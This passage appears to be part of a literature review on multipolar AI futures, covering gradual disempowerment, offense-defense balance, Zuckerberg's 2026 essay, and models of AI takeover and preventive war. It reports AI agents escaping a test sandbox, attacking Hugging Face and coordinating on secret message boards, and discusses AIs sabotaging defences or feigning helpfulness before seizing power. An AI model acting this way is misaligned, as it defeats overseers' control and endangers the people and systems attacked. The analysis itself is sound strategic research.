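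People also cannot rely on one institution to repair another. If AI takes most jobs and the state supports the unemployed, people keep an income, but the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Companies can meanwhile use their profits to influence voters and lawmakers. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing this. They quote a later estimate by Critch of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. The estimate is Critch's own judgement, not the output of a model or data set.

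*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of this kind, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could bring riots, bans or a collapse in the consumer spending that pays for data centres, and any of these might halt that progress while people still had some power. An interruption in one country would help less if rival countries carried on.

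### Copying the fastest growers

The best-known reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, a name Carlsmith traces to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that good values are no handicap, because people who have them can copy their most successful rivals' strategies and later use what they gain to pursue those values. Suppose such people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1 per cent. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each using the AI's strategy. On average, they would end up with 99 per cent of whatever there was to win.

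The reply doesn't require humans to work as well as machines. Carlsmith thinks they won't, and distinguishes who does the work from whose values direct it. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at fighting. In the same way, people could own AIs that compete as hard as any others and use the earnings as they liked. This works only if the AIs are aligned and aligning them doesn't slow them down much.

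In the growth example, the group that values human interests could save everything and grow by 10 per cent a year. After a century it would still have half of all wealth, and its wealth would be over six times as large as if it had grown by 8 per cent. This kind of selection favours patience, which is compatible with any values about the distant future.

A group that spends on human values now may not lose much, depending on what it buys. The example assumes that this spending always takes the same fraction of wealth. Suppose instead that it takes 2 per cent in the first year and then stays at the same sum, as it might if the group were feeding a fixed number of people. The group's growth rate soon approaches 10 per cent, and its share falls from 50 per cent to about 44 and stays there. Keeping people alive and comfortable could therefore be very cheap in the long run, but having people check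 every important decision would stay expensive because the number of decisions would grow with the economy.

Christiano's argument also needs the copying to be possible. Carlsmith lists several strategies that people with good values might be unable or unwilling to copy:

- lying, stealing and breaking promises
- methods that involve suffering or tyranny, which defeat the purpose of winning
- leaving frail human bodies undefended
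- acting without stopping to think about what is worth doing
- letting one's successors' values change, which saves the cost of preserving them

Carlsmith's hardest case is the locust, an agent that would burn everything in one galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner. In a race to settle other galaxies, it could get ahead of an agent that refused because it wanted to build something there. How much this matters depends on whether the first to arrive can hold what it has. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about warfare in space.

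As long as its rivals are still growing, a group that is saving always has a reason to put off spending for another year, because it would lose ground once it started. After a century of this, the group may come to value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith describes this as a steady pressure towards becoming a locust. It would affect the children and AIs that inherited the savings more than the people who began saving.

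### Law, property and agreements

Law can remove the advantage of a harmful trait. Hendrycks's second agent gains only if crime is profitable. If a fraud earns a million dollars and the authorities detect one in five such frauds, a fine of more than five million makes fraud lose money on average, and the agent that never considers it does better.

Taxes can do the same for growth. Bostrom proposes taxing the kinds of activity that crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidising the rest. In the growth example, a yearly transfer of 1 per cent of the faster group's wealth to the slower group would bring both to 9 per cent growth and keep each group's share of wealth at half. Keeping the slower group at a smaller share, such as a tenth of all wealth, would take a transfer of only 0.2 per cent.

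Bostrom argues, however, that a local power that imposed the tax would fall behind rivals that didn't. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution permanently. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps without international coordination, because the countries that gave people the least say could become the strongest.

Without a tax, people would have to rely on their property. If everyone's property were secure, those who cared about human interests could keep some of the world's wealth and spend it as they chose. Bostrom gives three reasons why this may fail. The more productive agents might rob the others, by force or by getting governments to pass laws in their favour. Owners' values may change over the generations. And if a million people want worthwhile lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay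 for them.

History only partly supports the first worry. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But most aristocrats kept their lives and at least some of their land. Those who held shares in the new industries would presumably have kept more influence, which suggests that people should own part of whatever is growing fastest.

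AI may also make agreements much easier to negotiate and enforce. In the hundred-company example, an agreement to keep checking would be worth 7 per cent of revenue to each company, so each would gain by spending anything less than that on enforcement. AIs could negotiate agreements quickly and monitor one another continuously. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might even open their motives to inspection and bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help people and AIs escape many traps in this way.

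Agreements don't work on competitors that can't be persuaded, and they must also bind anyone who enters the market later. They protect people only if people, or AIs that represent them, are among the parties. A hundred automated companies, for example, could agree to stop wasting money on competition and still give up the farmland that people need for food.

### Where selection is weak

Selection requires losers to shrink or disappear many times over, which happens in a market with thousands of firms but may not in a world of five great powers. North Korea has been poor for decades next to one of the world's most successful economies, and its government survives because attacking it would be too dangerous. If a few powers with advanced AI were just as secure, each could spend part of its wealth on its people for as long as it wished.

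There may also be no trait that wins everywhere. Carlsmith points out that a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If the conditions of competition keep changing, today's fastest growers may do badly later, and their lead won't compound for 300 years.

Security lets a power keep whatever values it has, and North Korea's government has not used its security to look after its people. Selection can also continue inside a secure power, among its companies, ministries and AI agents, unless its rulers restrain it. Fear of decline would discourage them from restraining it. Bostrom expects powers that foresee being outcompeted to cut back in advance on what they value, so the losses could begin long before any rival overtook them.

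The growth rates still matter if wealth can eventually overcome a defence. After a century, a group that grew by 10 per cent a year would be more than six times as rich as one that grew by 8 per cent. The slower group would then be safe only if defending itself cost less than a sixth as much as attacking it.

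## Whether several powers can hold one another in check

Many supporters of a multipolar world expect powers of similar strength to survive and to restrain one another, so that anyone who misuses AI will face others able to stop them. This works only if the powers can defend themselves against the weapons available at the time, and if no power gets so far ahead that it can strike before the others are ready.

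### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, set out the fullest recent version of this hope in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* in August 2026. He wants every person to have a superintelligent agent that serves that person's goals. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more money and skill. Likewise, he argues, one person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had that ability, people would use it to repair their own systems, which would end up safer than they are now.

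Zuckerberg also argues that no technical method can align one superintelligence with everyone's values, because people want incompatible things. Such a system would have to put some people's values first, so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that safety must come from competing interests that check one another. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

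The argument about values also counts against a balance of power, because the strongest parties' values get the most weight there too. A singleton that enforced only a few rules, such as a ban on private wars, could leave people free to disagree about everything else.

In the lawyer example, equally good lawyers lead to a fair verdict because a judge hears both sides and the state enforces the result, but rival states have no such judge. The lawyers also wouldn't be equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant's agent could still do far more work on a case.

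Zuckerberg wants those defending against criminals and terrorists to have more computing power than the attackers, and sometimes better models, so he doesn't rely on equality to stop them either. He also proposes that laboratories give the government partly trained versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. This resembles an ordinary country, where the police are stronger than any citizen, but nobody has that role among countries.

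He also identifies a threat to the balance. Once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. He imagines a system that makes itself 100 times more efficient. If it ran on 1 per cent of the world's computing power, it would have the equivalent of 100 per cent, which is more than the 99 per cent left to everyone else.

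Zuckerberg suggests two ways to keep a balance. Several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time, though he sees no reason to expect the resulting systems to be benevolent. Or the laboratories that serve individuals could build enough computing capacity to keep pace in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. But if one system made a hundredfold gain well before the others, they could not match it even with 99 per cent of the hardware. The plan therefore depends on laboratories making such gains close together in time.

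His answer on alignment is weaker. He reasons that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, developers must have aligned them with individuals' interests. But people can trust a system whose faults are rare or hidden, and an agent that planned to seize power would have strong reason to be helpful until it acted.

### Critics of the essay

Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*. In the series, one family's monopoly on dragons keeps a brutal peace, but the family splits, both sides have dragons, and a ruinous war follows. The column mainly objects that Zuckerberg's essay treats safety as a matter of who has power, when nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably. It also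 argues that the essay offers no answer to a disaster that people can't recover and learn from, such as an engineered pandemic.

A television plot is not evidence of what happens when power is divided. The objection about control is stronger, because a balance of power among people's agents protects people only if the agents obey them. If the agents don't obey, the balance is among AIs, and humans may not be part of it.

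In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that such a balance would be stable. Strategists spent whole careers on nuclear stability between two main players, and Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone superintelligence would involve 8.3 billion. Even if a stable balance existed, destructive cyberattacks might prevent the world from ever reaching it. Wroe also rejects the choice between giving the technology to everyone and concentrating it in a few hands, since elected governments can regulate access without keeping it for themselves.

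The critics disagree with Zuckerberg most sharply about biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the biological risks of their models, and governments to control the physical production of dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful cases started to appear.

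Wroe sees this separate treatment as an admission that the strategy is unreliable. It could also be sensible, because a company can repair its software in an afternoon, while vaccinating a population takes months. But waiting for harmful cases assumes that the first one will be small.

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports a more sympathetic reaction from Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future. Lane agrees that people need shared access to open-source AI to protect things like voting systems from hackers, but he thinks only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. A single supplier would also weaken the balance of power, because a billion agents with the same design could share a fault.

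### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending, usually expressed as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, defence has the advantage. Each ratio applies to only one kind of attack, so a country that is safe from invasion may still be helpless against missiles.

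*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between offense and defense can change as spending grows, even if both sides always spend equally. For example, a wall along half a border achieves little because the attacker can go round it, but a wall twice as long covers the whole border. Doubling the defender's spending therefore more than doubles the protection.

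Their model of software attacks works in a similar way. Suppose a system has *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker finds *a* of them and the defender finds *d*, with each side searching at random and independently. The defender repairs everything it finds, so the attacker can use only what the defender missed. On average, that leaves

*a* × (*N* − *d*) / *N*

usable vulnerabilities. With 100 vulnerabilities and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

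| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Usable by the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | about 1 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides find few vulnerabilities, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both helps the attacker. Once each side finds more than half of the vulnerabilities, the defender's extra repairs matter more than the attacker's extra discoveries. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where growth in both armies first helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defender's line and later helps the defender close them.

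AI that searches for vulnerabilities cheaply has the same effect as more spending by both sides. In the long run this could make software much safer, as Zuckerberg expects, but the defender has to find nearly all the vulnerabilities. If an attacker needs only one, finding 90 out of 100 is not enough. Programmers also keep adding new vulnerabilities, and the defender must find them faster than they appear.

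The defender would benefit if both sides used similar AI models. If the same model found the same 50 vulnerabilities for each side, the defender could fix them all, leaving the attacker none to exploit. Similarity makes AI models poor backups for one another, but here it would be an advantage, unless the attacker had a better model.

The model also assumes that defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing. Leading technology firms pay for the best protection, but a small hospital with old software may not, even if the tools are cheap.

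Experts disagree about whether attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict today. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that cyberattacks played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which suggests they may be less useful to an aggressor than many people thought.

In other fields, more spending may never favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows the pattern of their software model. In biology, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. This is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's plan to give defenders more computing power, which helps only if there is a defence to find.

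A partial shift towards defence can also make states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to keep the peace. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and limited. The worst case is a moderate advantage for attack, since the states then pay for large armies and fight large wars when deterrence fails. This ranking assumes both states' losses are limited, so it would not hold for a quick war that killed everyone.

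### Software security in 2026

Events in 2026 showed what AI can do as an attacker. Platformer reports that an OpenAI agent that should have been in an isolated test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had coordinated their escape on secret message boards, which they recreated after the company deleted them. By August, AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, according to Chan and Ortutay, and one of the models was Meta's.

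The same attack provides evidence in the defenders' favor. Zuckerberg reports that Hugging Face used widely available open models to patch its vulnerabilities. Developers have also tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model to selected security teams first, and Anthropic did something similar with Mythos.

These cases don't settle whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI. Successful break-ins make the news, but few people hear about attacks that failed because somebody had fixed the software. The incidents also came from models in testing, so they are weak evidence of how much criminals have gained. They do show that AI can already attack well-resourced technology companies, while most organisations have not yet used it to repair everything they run. This roughly matches what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts for the early stage, when both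 sides find more vulnerabilities but the defender still misses many.

### If anyone could destroy a city

Checks between rival powers help only if the danger comes from those powers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a danger that comes from ordinary people. In his example, physicists in the 1930s discover a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The secret would eventually get out, and no government could remove all the glass and metal from the world. Even if nearly everyone behaved well, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happened.

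Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom regards this as luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable-world hypothesis states that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

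- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where states' vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would help destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

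Changing people's motives would not help much. If one person in a million wanted mass destruction, there would be about 8,300 such people worldwide. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the next weapon would let each of them kill a million people or everyone. If one person could kill everyone, the roughly 4,150 who remained would still be far too many.

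A different kind of black ball, a weapon that let whoever struck first safely destroy the other side, would threaten the balance between states. Each state would have a strong incentive to use it, though all of them would be better off if nobody did. Equal strength wouldn't protect them, because neither side could defend itself against a first strike.

Bostrom's general solution would require states to have policing good enough to stop almost any attempt at mass destruction, and a world governing body strong enough to make every state cooperate. To show what the policing might involve, he describes a necklace fitted with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, with AI monitoring the recordings. If this system cost about $140 per person a year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

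He accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He doesn't say that these dangers are smaller than the ones the system would prevent. But the hypothesis implies that if one person with a pathogen could kill billions, every state in a multipolar world would need to police its own people almost perfectly, because a single careless or unwilling state would endanger the rest.

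### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks better defences could make such a regime unnecessary. Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, describe his proposal to speed up technologies that protect people instead of slowing AI down. Examples include vaccines and Starlink, the satellite network that can keep people online when cables fail. The approach overlaps with Bostrom's advice to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but Bostrom cautions that this is not enough on its own if a weapon stays ahead of any defence.

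*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads by 2030 to either utopia or human extinction. Buterin argues that people should strengthen their defences instead of trying to hunt down every potential attacker. Hunting down every attacker requires a hegemon that watches everyone, and a powerful AI could take over the hegemon's surveillance and use it to attack. Defences are harder to turn against the people they protect. In the scenario, the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, so Buterin expects the second strongest to be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters that protect people from disease.

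Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that armour is better where feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody can go through life in body armour. He also thinks defence would fail if all the most powerful AIs were misaligned. Buterin's filters and sensors require a capable AI that wants to build them. Abram Demski adds, in the same discussion, that misaligned AIs could make poor versions of any device that would obstruct them. Even hundreds of AI companies might not help if they all trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

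Tom Davidson is more hopeful. He suggests that a company's staff could ask human experts to list the best defensive projects and compare the results with the AI's own list, so that suspicious omissions would stand out. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could fund plenty of impressive projects while neglecting the few that mattered, and that people would disagree about whether this was sabotage or bad judgement. Davidson's check seems worth making, but it gets weaker as AIs come to know more than the experts.

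Defensive technology therefore protects a multipolar world best against small groups and AIs that are not far ahead. It reduces the need for surveillance, even if it can't remove it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another participant, doubts that it will arrive in time. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, which should be much easier than stopping a pandemic.

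### Defenders who obey the law

Even an equally capable defender may be at a disadvantage because it has to obey the law. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) point out that an attacking AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, manipulate people and pay helpers with stolen money. An AI that acts for a company can protect its clients' computers but has few legal powers elsewhere. A police AI can act only after somebody breaks the law, and only within its own country. An army's AI can act abroad, but doing so may start a war.

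A lawful defender also has advantages. It can use public money, work openly with the authorities and ask people for help, while an attacker has to hide. Barten and Martin think either side could have the overall advantage. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, but those powers would themselves endanger citizens. A defender that ignored the law altogether might have to take over the country to keep operating.

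Another concern is that an attacker may need to win in only one field. Several imperfect defences are usually safer than one because an attack that gets through the first may fail at the next, but this works only if they guard against the same attack. Secure software doesn't stop a biological virus, and if a pathogen alone were enough for a takeover, success in every other field would not save the defender. The law can make this worse, because the police would have no grounds to intervene if an AI could gain control entirely through legal persuasion and purchases.

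### The lag-attack-defence model

In the cases so far, the two sides started at the same time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what happens if one AI arrives first and can use its head start to eliminate the others. In their model, an attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't completed a defence. A completed defence works against all attacks.

The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own goals and can begin to plan an attack or a defence. Attack time and defence time are how long it then takes to plan and carry out each. The lag is how much later the second AI starts its takeoff.

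If the clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins, the leader can strike after

takeoff time + attack time,

and the follower is safe after

lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it drops out. The leader wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if

attack time < lag + defence time.

A slow takeoff therefore doesn't make a multipolar outcome more likely in this model, as long as it is equally slow for both AIs and leaves the lag unchanged. The condition also favours the attacker. When an attack takes ten days and a defence takes five, the leader still wins if the other AI lags by more than five days.

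The leader is certain to win if either defence or the lag alone takes longer than attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to set a minimum for the probability of a unipolar outcome. In one example, someone who expects the lag to be months, and attack and defence to take days, assigns probabilities of 70, 20, 1 and 1 per cent to the orderings that guarantee victory, so the probability that one power will prevail is at least 92 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, attack takes longer than the lag and longer than defence, and the outcome depends on whether it also takes longer than the two combined.

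For more exact results, they treat each length of time as a normally distributed variable, with a mean and a standard deviation (SD) that describes how uncertain it is. They give two cases:

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that one power prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | nearly 1 |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | about 0.003 |

If the unit is days, the follower in the top row needs 63 days on average and the leader needs six. In the bottom row, the follower is ready after 18 days on average and the attack takes 30. The 12-day difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the leader would finish first only if the difference fell nearly three standard deviations below its average.

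The very low probability in the bottom row depends on knowing the times to within a few days, and nobody can estimate anywhere near that precisely how long a superintelligence would need for an attack. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack time were ten days instead of three, with the same averages, the chance of a unipolar outcome would be about 20 per cent.

### Whether the leader would attack

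The simple model assumes that the leader attacks whenever it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader choose by comparing the values of winning, failing and leaving its rival alone. If these are worth 100, 0 and 50, the leader attacks when its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If failure is worth 45 instead, because the rival can't do much in return, a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough. If failure is worth 0 but leaving the rival alone is worth 95, the leader won't attack even with a 92 per cent chance of winning.

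They expect most leaders to attack unless failure carries a heavy penalty, because a rival left alone may later get in the way or strike first. They expect this partly because they are writing about AIs that seek power. A government or company in charge of an obedient AI might be satisfied with its share of the world, or might fear its own voters. The victim could also have nuclear weapons, and might retaliate even if the attack on its AI succeeded. But a leader that expected to lose its lead soon might see little value in peace.

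The leader must also know that it leads. An AI that might be the follower has more reason to build a defence and less reason to attack, because its attack would come later than it hoped and a rival might destroy it while it was preparing. A follower's attack succeeds only if the lag plus attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time, which is a much harder condition to meet. Ignorance about who leads therefore makes attacks less likely in the model. This result depends on the AIs being unable to bargain, since rivals that can bargain may need to know one another's strength to agree on terms.

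The more rivals a leading power has, the harder it is to defeat them all. If the leader had an independent 92 per cent chance against each rival, its chance of defeating every one would be about 72 per cent with four rivals and 47 per cent with nine. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks. But if the rivals all ran similar software, the same method might work against all of them.

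Takeoff time cancels out of the algebra only if both AIs take equally long. If the leader had more chips and finished its takeoff in six months, while the follower needed ten, the effective lag would be four months longer than the gap between their starting dates. Being aligned could also lengthen an AI's takeoff.

Bostrom also argued that the shape of a takeoff matters, even if it is the same for every project. Suppose AI takes nine months to go from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI is doing most of that work. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape makes no difference in their model, where only time decides who wins. They accept that it could matter if success depended on how capable the two sides were, which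 seems more realistic.

Buterin makes a similar point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of their power stays the same, but if that rate keeps rising, a small lead widens. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. The follower's defence is much less likely to hold in the second case.

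### The leads of 2026

The strongest public models from different American companies are close in capability, and the best open-weight Chinese models are three to seven months behind. Zuckerberg writes that rivals copy new ideas within months, and that even a two-month lead is very valuable. In the model, when a defence takes one month, a leader two months ahead wins if its attack takes less than three months. With a lead of six and a half months, the attack can take up to seven and a half months.

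Whether these leads are dangerous depends mainly on the kind of attack. A cyberattack might take days or weeks, in which case even today's short leads would be long enough to carry one out. An attack that needed new factories or a robot army could take years. Davidson argues to Kokotajlo that an aligned AI six months behind could still defend people because building things in the physical world is slow, and he sees this as a reason not to merge all AI projects into one.

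Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too long, since the leader might find a strategy the follower had not considered, or sabotage the follower's defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another while AI was improving itself. But he expects that aligning its AI would delay a company by more than three months. If he is right, the aligned AI that people would rely on for protection is likely to be among the followers.

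Measured gaps between today's AI systems are only a rough guide to the lag in the model, because they compare test scores and no released system is known to be capable of disempowering a rival superpower. The gaps also leave out unreleased systems. In August 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a system called Astra, which might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities, and was pausing internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (2026) ranked the public GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that was essentially the same system, OpenAI had it for more than three months before the public did, which is longer than the lead Zuckerberg calls so valuable.

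Holding back a model like Astra keeps it from criminals and gives defenders time to repair their software. It also creates a period when outsiders can't use the model to check the laboratory's power, which is what Zuckerberg fears most. Giving security teams and governments early access would shorten that period for some defenders, but it would leave out rival states, which are the most likely to fear an attack.

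Rival laboratories have unreleased models too, so the gap between their best private models may be shorter or longer than the gap between their public ones, and probably none of them knows which. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, this uncertainty should make a leader hesitate to attack. It also means a follower can't tell how soon it will need a defence.

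## Why powers with advanced AI might fight

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of attack and defence assumes that rivals can't make deals. Real rivals usually can, and they have good reason to, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid losing lives and money. An explanation of war must therefore show why they failed to agree, not just what they were fighting over.

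Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole prize, and the war would do damage worth 0.1 to each side. A can expect 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, from fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives it more than 0.5. B can expect 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 0.7. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, equal to the combined damage to the two sides, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

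Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from war while others suffer the losses, although he thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice. He then gives three reasons why rational states might fail to reach a bargain. They may have secrets they can't credibly reveal, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or what they both want may be impossible to divide.

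### Hidden strength

Optimism on both sides can remove the bargaining range, the set of deals that both prefer to war. If each side expects to lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the disputed prize by fighting, and A puts its chance of victory at 60 per cent while B puts its own at 70 per cent, A wants more than 50 per cent of the prize and B wants more than 60 per cent, so no division satisfies both. With these losses, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

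Rivals can't easily settle a disagreement about their relative strength by sharing information, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and the other knows this. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. According to Fearon, Japan couldn't correct them because they would not have believed an announcement of its strength, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

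Advanced AI could make such secrets easier to share safely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that an AI inspector could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project obeys its declared limits. A similar inspector might confirm a state's strength without revealing its plans, which is what Japan needed. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the state with the better AI might be able to fool it.

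Advanced AI also gives states more to hide from each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors looking for one would also see much of the other.

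In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, in her view. But Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

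*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses the 1930s to show that better information doesn't always bring peace. Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it learned more, it became surer that no concession it was willing to make would be enough. Inspecting a rival's AI could likewise lead to war if it revealed a project the inspecting state would not tolerate.

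### A coming shift in power

Two states that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them is about to become much stronger. The state that is weaker today could promise to be generous later, but no higher authority can enforce that promise.

Suppose that A and B now share a benefit worth 1 in every period. A's chance of winning a war is 60 per cent in this period and will be 90 per cent from the next one onwards. A war costs each side 0.1 in every period. If B fights now, it can expect 0.3 per period. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole benefit, worth 1, this period. From the next period, A can expect 0.8 per period from fighting, so it won't accept less, and B will get at most 0.2.

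B's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it places on a benefit in the next period as a fraction of the same benefit now. B fights if

0.3 > (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.2.

The right-hand side is the average value of waiting, weighted by how much B cares about the present and the future. The condition holds whenever δ is above 0.875, so a patient state attacks at once even if its rival offers it everything this period. In Fearon's version, where states suffer the losses from war only once and the rising side makes all the demands, the threshold is about 0.68.

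The length of a period also matters. The table assumes that B values each year at 95 per cent of the previous one, and that A's chance of victory starts at 60 per cent in every case.

| A's later chance of victory | B fights if its discount factor exceeds | Years of receiving everything that would keep B at peace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | never fights | 0 |
| 85% | 0.93 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.875 | 2.6 |
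| 99% | 0.79 | 4.7 |

A has time to compensate B in advance if the rise is slow, but not if it is fast. This counts against Kreps's case for a quick race, which would shorten the period of guesswork but also make the shift in power more sudden.

Powell derives a general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. Here the saving is 0.2, so a perfectly patient B will fight over a shift of 0.3 but not over one of 0.2. He finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including civil wars and disputes over territory that would give its holder a military advantage.

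Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily because it fears invasion. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

### Preventive war over superintelligence

A state that expects its rival to reach superintelligence first is in B's position, probably in the bottom row of the table. Few governments could hand over everything for nearly five years, and a self-improving AI might leave them less than five months to do so. On these numbers, preventive war looks like the natural result of a close race.

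The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that both states know and agree on the odds, that neither minds gambling, that the winner keeps everything forever, and that a war now would prevent the rise. They also assume far too little damage for a war between nuclear powers. Even with the shift to 99 per cent, a perfectly patient B would stay at peace if the war did each side damage worth more than about a fifth of the prize, and a nuclear exchange would do more than that in almost any dispute. But Fearon measures damage against what is at stake, and a ruler who expected a superintelligent rival to end the regime for good might accept enormous losses to prevent it.

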